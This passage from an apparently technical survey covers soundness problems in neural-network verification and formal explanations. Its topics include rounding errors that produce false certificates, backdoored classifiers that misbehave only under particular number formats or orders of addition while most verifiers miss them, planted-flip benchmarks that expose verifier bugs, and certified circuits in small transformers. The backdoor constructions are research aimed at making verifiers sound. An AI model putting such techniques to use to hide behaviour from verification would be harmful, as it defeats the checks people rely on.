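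The proof contains no mistake, but the computer evaluates a different function from the one in the proof.

Verifiers also round during their calculations. The usual remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range always contains the exact value. This doesn't help in the example, because the exact score is at least 1.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certificates from two verifiers by looking at inputs whose distance from a flip is almost exactly the budget. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, asked whether a more cautious method would avoid the problem. The method computes an upper limit on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. It certifies an input if the margin is larger than this limit times the budget,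 which is the largest straight-line distance the input may move. The limit is usually too high, which leaves some slack that might absorb rounding errors. The certifier that Murray tested also does its own calculations in exact fractions, and its developers had formally verified it.

It still issued false certificates. Murray found 30 for each of three image classifiers, but only at budgets between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the budgets researchers normally use for these models (0.141 to 0.3), a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

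Murray then altered the models as in the example above, adding a constant of a million or more to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. The altered MNIST model classified 98.33 per cent of test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent. At the normal budget, an attack now refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. It also refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and 370 (7.9 per cent) for CIFAR-10. The original and altered models are almost identical in exact arithmetic, so a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic cannot distinguish between them.

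For honestly trained models, the risk from rounding therefore looks small at normal budgets. But Murray attributes this partly to most images passing with slack, and VeriX uses up slack as it frees features, so rounding may matter more for formal explanations than for ordinary robustness tests. Murray also lists Marabou, the verifier in VeriX, among the tools that assume exact arithmetic throughout.

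Murray's own certifier also bounds how much rounding can change the outputs anywhere within the budget, and requires the margin to cover that change too. It rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted. The table gives the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified, for single precision. GPUPoly, an existing verifier, also accounts for rounding, but the version used here underestimates it.

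| | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray, exact arithmetic assumed | 95.4% | 79.5% | 36.0% |
| Murray, rounding included | 95.2% | 78.5% | 17.0% |
| GPUPoly, exact arithmetic assumed | 97.1% | 49.4% | 41.3% |
| GPUPoly, rounding included | 96.7% | 17.5% | 3.0% |

Measuring the rounding errors in advance with a more precise run raised Murray's CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5 per cent. In double precision (53 significant binary digits), neither tool lost any certificates. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and its certificates cover changes to all features at once.

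### The same network on different machines

Rounding also depends on the order of operations. In single precision, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ gives 2 when added from left to right, because every intermediate result can be represented exactly. If the ones are instead added to 2²⁴ one at a time, both are lost to rounding, and subtracting 2²⁴ gives 0. A verifier that bounds the sum in the first order gives exactly 2. The order a deployed network uses can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs it handles at once.

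In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) therefore separate theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network can produce. To test practical soundness, the researchers hid sums like the one above in an MNIST classifier. When the number format or the order of addition gives the sum a certain value, the network gives wrong answers. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when a graphics processor handled ten at a time, but only 0.11 per cent when it handled them one by one.

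They ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images for each kind of backdoor:

| What triggers the backdoor | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|
| A different number format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 10 of 10 |

The hardest version gave no wrong answers in the eight environments tested, so those ten failures concern an order of addition that is possible but was not observed. Each of the other backdoors worked in at least one environment.

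Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier. They expect such a verifier to need strong assumptions about the machine, such as a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly. Calculating the proof more precisely would not help, because the proof would still describe the network in exact arithmetic.

### Catching verifiers that certify falsely

Unlike backdoors, which require someone who controls the network's parameters, bugs in the verifier can affect anyone. They are hard to notice because, when one verifier reports a proof and no attack finds a flip, the proof may be correct or the attacks may be too weak.

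Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, solved this by planting known flips that attacks miss. They picked a random altered input near the edge of the budget and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else nearby. Training against each new attack tended to undo the resistance to earlier ones, so they trained on the altered inputs from up to 300 recent rounds together. They kept a case only if AutoAttack and projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps both failed to find a flip. This left 206 cases in 26 small networks.

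A verifier that certifies any of these cases is wrong. The table shows the results for the verifiers' standard settings.

| Verifier | False certificates | Cases tested | Affected networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 10 | 206 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | 10 | 206 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | none |
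| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | none |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a software package that both use. The package treated average-pooling layers, which replace small windows of an image with their averages, as if the window always moved by exactly its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the package gave wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers used the test cases to fix the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

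No verifier issued a false certificate for the plain fully connected or convolutional ReLU networks, the kinds used in most experiments on formal explanations. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a verifier also passes if it neither certifies nor refutes a case, and most verifiers did neither for most of the planted cases.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, has since adopted the benchmark. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) note in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that every case in that year's version had a counterexample, so any "proved" answer probably meant a bug. The 2026 version added a residual network.

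*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule that gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. On the main set of benchmarks, eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer counted as wrong. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one alongside 3,164 solved cases, while Agate, an unfinished prototype, had 955. These counts combine false proofs with claimed flips that lacked a valid counterexample, so they do not give a rate of false certificates. Vibecheck came second with no wrong answers, although its developers say they had an AI model write the code.

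Rounding can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is valid. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other "refuted" it. In 2026 the organisers required the altered input to lie exactly within the limits and ran every network in one fixed software version. If the flip then held only within a tolerance of 0.0001 on the outputs, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof.

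### Proofs that a separate program can check

When a verifier finds a flip, the altered input is the evidence. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that a "proved" answer usually comes with no evidence, even though verifiers can exceed 20,000 lines of code. Proof-producing verifiers record why no flip exists, in a form that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proof production to a verifier that combines linear constraints with case splits.

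The toy network with features a and b from the section on approximate verification shows what such a proof contains. Splitting it into two cases showed that its margin, h₁ − h₂ + 0.5, is always at least 0.5, where h₁ = ReLU(a + b) and h₂ = ReLU(a − b). The recorded proof contains that split and, for each branch, the constraints that combine to give the result:

- if a is at least b: h₁ ≥ a + b, h₂ = a − b, and twice the constraint b ≥ 0;
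- if a is at most b: h₁ ≥ 0 and h₂ = 0.

The verifier has to find the right split and the right multiples of each constraint, while the checker only confirms that the branches cover every case and that the sums are correct. If rounding produces a false conclusion, the sums in some branch are wrong and the check fails.

For formal explanations, one such proof is enough to certify the irrelevant set, even if VeriX made hundreds of queries, because the last successful query covers all the freed features together.

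The main obstacle is the size of the proofs. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, note that a proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. A format that always kept proofs short would imply that NP equals coNP, which is unproven and may well be false. Proofs can still be made much shorter, because verifiers record many intermediate bounds that the final argument never uses. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, trace which bounds each branch depends on and delete the rest. This shrank proofs by 37 to 82 per cent on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but verification took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

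*TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean, a proof assistant, to check certificates against a formal definition of the network. Outside solvers can produce the certificates by any method.

Few verifiers produce proofs so far, and Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them in the competition as a long-term goal. A checked proof also rules out only errors in the verifier. If the proof describes the network in exact arithmetic, the one-feature network at the start of this section would pass the check, but its output would still flip in single precision.

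### What a true certificate covers

Even a true certificate can mean less than a reader assumes, because it holds only for one input, one budget and one set of allowed changes. With a tiny budget, even features the network relies on can be certified as irrelevant.

A large budget causes a different problem, because the allowed changes may alter what the image shows. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues collected flips that α,β-CROWN found on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one example, an image labelled 0 turns into one that looks like a 6, and the network classifies it as a 6. They count such a flip as a false positive, since a person could reasonably agree with the new label.

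They first judged the flips with groups of other classifiers, accepting any label that about 30 per cent of a group chose. This test found that 6.9 per cent of the MNIST flips and 1.95 per cent of the CIFAR-10 flips were false positives. They then checked one network per dataset by hand and counted 79 false positives among 695 MNIST flips (11.4 per cent, although the paper states 12.86) and 35 among 615 CIFAR-10 flips (5.7 per cent).

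These flips are misleading evidence that a network is fragile, but they can still be useful in an explanation. If changing certain pixels turns a 0 into a real 6, those pixels help make it a 0. The reader only needs to know that the explanation includes them for this reason and not because the network made an error.

### Features that depend on each other

Allowed changes can also produce impossible inputs, which researchers can exclude with the background rules described earlier. Cooper and Amgoud (2024) show in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* that excluding these inputs creates a new problem when one feature determines another.

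Suppose a classifier answers "yes" whenever it is not raining and ignores its other feature, whether the road is wet. Suppose we also add, as background knowledge, the rule that rain always makes the road wet. On a day with no rain and a dry road, "no rain" and "dry road" are then each a minimal explanation, because under the rule a dry road implies no rain. Without the rule, "no rain" is the only minimal explanation. Background knowledge can therefore put a feature that the classifier ignores into a formally correct explanation.

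An input can have very many such explanations. In another of their examples, a classifier reads only the last of its n features, and a rule makes that feature 1 exactly when enough of the others are 1. With 21 features, the input whose features are all 1 has 184,757 minimal explanations, and only one includes the feature the classifier reads.

Cooper and Amgoud propose comparing explanations by coverage, the set of possible inputs each applies to. They discard an explanation if another one covers all the same inputs and more. "No rain" applies to days with dry or wet roads, while "dry road" applies only to days with dry roads, so "no rain" remains. In the 21-feature example, only the explanation with the last feature remains.

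This approach has limits. If two features always determine each other, such as age and year of birth on a fixed date, their explanations cover exactly the same inputs, so both remain even if the classifier uses only one of the features. Explanations also become much harder to compute. Working from a sample of possible inputs reduces the computation, but the explanations of different decisions may be inconsistent with each other. For images, it is hard to see how anyone could write down all the rules that determine which pictures are possible.

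Defenders of formal explanations can reply that all these limits are part of the claim. Anyone can read the budget, the allowed changes and the background rules, object to them, and rerun the verifier with different ones. A SHAP score or a saliency map doesn't specify which changes would leave the decision the same, so no single input can prove it wrong. Because formal explanations are precise, Zhou and colleagues could expose a bug with a handful of inputs, and Cooper and Amgoud could demonstrate their objection with two features.

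The reply is convincing about the budget and the rules, but less so about the arithmetic. A typical certificate gives ε but not the number format, the order of operations or the software version, and Szász and colleagues showed that changing any of these can change the decision. The reply also depends on readers taking the stated limits into account. Someone who sees a highlighted region may conclude that the network ignores everything else, and only experiments with readers can show how often that happens.

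## Language models and transformers: what has been certified so far

Nearly all the proofs of irrelevance described so far concern images or tables. For text, researchers first have to decide which changes to allow, because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount, such as 0.05, the way a pixel's brightness can.

### Words as features

A text classifier converts each word into a list of numbers called its embedding. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that affect the answer in similar ways. The network receives these numbers, but the features to be explained are the words. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) defines two ways a freed word's embedding may change. It can move up to a distance ε in any direction, or anywhere within the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the k nearest words.

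Suppose each embedding has two numbers, "good" is at (1, 1), and the nearest words are "great" at (2, 1) and "fine" at (1, 3). The box lets the first number vary from 1 to 2 and the second from 1 to 3, so a proof for the box covers both replacements. If ten words can vary and each has a box containing 25 words, one proof covers about 95 trillion texts. But the box also contains points such as (2, 3), which may not correspond to any word. If the decision changes at such a point, "good" stays in the explanation even if no real replacement changes the decision.

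La Malfa and colleagues look for the smallest explanation, not just a minimal one. One of their two algorithms uses the hitting-set theorem described earlier. It picks the smallest set of words that includes at least one changed word from every flip found so far, and a verifier checks whether that set is sufficient. If the verifier finds another flip, the algorithm picks again with that flip included. It stops when the verifier proves a set sufficient, at which point no smaller sufficient set can exist.

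Flips that change only a few words narrow the choice most, so the algorithm also runs attacks designed to find them. On one short text, these attacks cut the running time from more than two hours to 79 seconds.

As far as La Malfa and colleagues knew, their method was the first to give text explanations with provable guarantees of robustness and optimality. The networks had at most six layers and 20,000 parameters. They represented each word with five numbers and took texts of up to 100 words.

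They also checked explanations from Anchors, the sampling-based method. On film reviews and tweets, these explanations had an average precision of at least 97 per cent, meaning that random changes to the other words rarely altered the decision. Yet at most 12.5 per cent were sufficient within the boxes, and for one network none were. Some of the failures may occur at points in the boxes that do not correspond to any word. The algorithm can repair an insufficient explanation by adding the fewest words that make it sufficient.

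The same method can test for bias. If changing only the names in a film review can flip the decision, every sufficient set includes at least one name. A single verifier query can check this.

Text benchmarks have not grown much since. Ladner and colleagues describe safeNLP, the text benchmark in the 2026 verifier competition. A language model converts a whole sentence into an embedding, and a separate classifier with about 4,000 parameters takes 30 numbers from it as input. One version detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The verifier has to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same throughout a box around the inputs produced by rewordings of the sentence. The proof doesn't cover the language model, and it cannot show which words are irrelevant, because the classifier doesn't receive separate words.

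### Why transformers are harder to verify

Modern language models are transformers, which rely on attention. For each position in the text, an attention layer computes scores for other positions by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key. It then converts the scores into weights and uses them to average information from those positions.

Both the query and the key depend on the input, so their product stays nonlinear even once we know which ReLU units are active. Bounds on the product can also be loose because, as with x − x, interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent. If a query and a key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but interval arithmetic allows any value from −1 to 1. Converting scores into weights usually involves exponentials, and most transformers also normalise their internal values by dividing by a standard deviation.

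The competition's transformer benchmark therefore uses very small image classifiers, with two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Their designers replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind. Size alone does not explain the difficulty, since the competition also includes a convolutional network with 138 million parameters, though some of that network's tests change only a single pixel. Recent research on tighter bounds for attention includes *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) and *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026).

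### From words to internal components

Explanations can also name parts of the network instead of parts of the input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how networks compute their answers by looking for circuits. A circuit is a small set of components, such as neurons or attention heads, that produces a particular behaviour. Claiming that the other components are irrelevant is like claiming that the other input features are irrelevant, except that the sufficient set is now the circuit.

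The usual test of a circuit replaces the outputs of the components outside it with zeros, averages or values recorded on other inputs, a step known as patching. The circuit passes if the model still shows the behaviour on a sample of inputs, but it might still fail on other inputs or with different replacements.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define two guarantees that close these gaps:

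- **Input robustness:** for every input in a stated region, the circuit's output stays within δ of the full network's, with the other components fixed at chosen values.
- **Patching robustness:** for each given input, the output stays within δ whatever values the other components take, as long as some input in a stated region could produce those values.

Input robustness can be certified by joining a copy of the circuit to the full network, feeding both the same input, and using a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For patching robustness, the full network receives a second input, which supplies the replacement values.

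They then remove components one at a time and keep each removal that passes the check. The table compares circuits checked only on sample images with circuits certified for input robustness. TaxiNet is a network that uses camera images to steer an aircraft on the ground.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components in the network | 31 | 72 | 48 | 8 |
| Circuit size, sampled | 12.6 | 16.5 | 28.9 | 5.8 |
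| Circuit size, certified | 15.8 | 19.2 | 29.6 | 6.8 |
| Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | 19.2% | 46.5% | 27.6% | 9.5% |
| Time per certified circuit | 10 min | 50 min | 17 min | 3 min |

Most sampled circuits failed somewhere near the images used to find them, and adding an average of one to three components was enough for a guarantee. But the comparison overstates the certified method's advantage, because the sampled circuits had to match the network on only three images each. A search that also attacked the circuit near those images might have found most of the failures in much less time.

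The certificates for image classifiers also bound only the score of the correct class. Another class's score could change by more than δ, so the circuit might choose a different class from the full network.

Patching robustness was harder to achieve on CIFAR-10, where the certified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, leaving only about six that could be called irrelevant.

### Adding a component can break a circuit

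A sufficient set of features stays sufficient when it grows, but a circuit may not. Hadad and colleagues give an example with three components whose outputs combine as

output = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x,

where x lies between 0 and 1. The full network outputs x. With the other components set to zero, the last component alone also outputs x, so it is a perfect circuit. Adding the first component changes the output to 2x.

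The one-at-a-time procedure fails here. Removing any single component from the full network changes the output, so the procedure stops with all three components in place. It never tests removing the two ReLU terms together, which would have left the output unchanged.

Hadad and colleagues prove that requiring the circuit to pass both robustness checks at once restores the guarantee of minimality, under two conditions. The replacement values must come from a region at least as large as the input region, and values from different inputs must be freely combinable. In the example, the two ReLU terms could then take different values and would no longer cancel. The last component alone would fail, leaving the full network as the only circuit, so the stricter test can make the explanation trivial.

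*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses random deletions from the dataset to certify that limited edits to the data would not change which circuit a search finds. That circuit could still leave out components that matter.

### A GPT-2-sized circuit rebuilt for proof

Hadad and colleagues tested only vision models. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studies language models on two simple tasks: closing a quotation with the matching single or double mark, and closing a bracket with the matching type. The aim is to prove four properties of a circuit:

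- it makes the same choice as a short symbolic program;
- changes to irrelevant content do not alter the choice;
- every connection in the circuit is needed for at least one input;
- small changes to the circuit's final internal values do not alter the choice.

A solver verified all four for both tasks on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, where each task had 128 possible inputs. The same approach was intractable on a model the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because each internal vector has 768 numbers and the attention products create nonlinear formulas too large for the solver.

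Experiments on the larger model also showed the weakness of testing circuits on samples. Somani selected circuits using one set of prompts, tested them once on new prompts, then added those prompts to the selection set and repeated the process.

| Prompts used for selection | New prompts | Quotation circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
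| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The first bracket circuit was right on all 256 selection prompts but failed on nine new ones. The last circuit made no errors, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads. By the earlier sampling formula, even 512 random prompts without an error would not rule out an error rate of about 0.9 per cent. Prompts that were also used to choose the circuit are even weaker evidence.

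Somani therefore rebuilt the model so that a proof became possible:

1. The starting model used piecewise-linear replacements for two standard functions, including the one that turns attention scores into weights.
2. Further training removed all 25 normalisation steps. The model's prediction loss rose by only 0.0087, from 3.1969 to 3.2056.
3. Short programs replaced two attention heads. Each program chooses which positions to read from the identity and position of the tokens (the words or word pieces the model processes), so the query-key products disappear.
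4. A final round of training adjusted only the parameters attached to these programs.

The restriction in step 4 was necessary. When Somani trained the whole model, it gave the right answers and the programs looked like an explanation, but removing both programs did not change its decisions.

The final quotation circuit has three connections and uses only one of the two program heads. All four properties hold on 1,280 listed prompts, and the complete check takes 67 seconds. For each prompt, the calculation reduces to exact arithmetic. The last step is linear, so the largest safe change to each internal value is

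radius = lead of the chosen mark / sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' output weights.

For example, with a lead of 0.6 and a sum of 30, each value could change by up to 0.02. The smallest radius across the prompts was 0.015.

These changes apply to the circuit's internal values, not to the words of the prompt. The proof that irrelevant content does not matter covers only the listed prompts, and running the circuit on all of them would establish the same result. A solver found that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

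The rest of the model also does more than the word "irrelevant" suggests. With both original heads removed, the model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, because it already had another route to the answer. This resembles OR at (1, 1), where either feature is enough and neither is needed. The proof shows that the rebuilt circuit is sufficient on these prompts when everything outside it is set to zero, but not that the original model used this circuit.

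### The limit in late 2026

In December 2025, Durand did not expect formal verification of language models any time soon. Since then, researchers have extended verification to models of GPT-2's size, but the guarantees are narrow or partly empirical.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether small internal changes can alter the next token predicted by GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters. The check must rule out every other token in a vocabulary of 50,257. Part of the bound comes from measurements multiplied by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, an attack changed the predicted token for two samples that the method had certified, at budgets of 0.0005 and 0.001. Raising the factor to 2 removed the known failures, but choosing the factor this way does not prove that the bound holds.

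Ladner and colleagues' reference list includes ZonoGPT, a September 2026 paper by Duong, Le and Nguyen on a method intended for large GPT models. *CertMoE* (2026) applies smoothing to language models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Smoothing usually gives guarantees with a stated probability. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), solvers and bound-based methods still work only on small networks, but progress suggests that individual properties of models with billions of parameters will become verifiable.

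None of these results proves that particular words in a prompt are irrelevant to a full language model's answer. Such a proof would have to cover replacing those words with others, and a budget of 0.001 is probably too small to reach another word's embedding. If the answer is longer than one token, the proof would also have to cover every later prediction.
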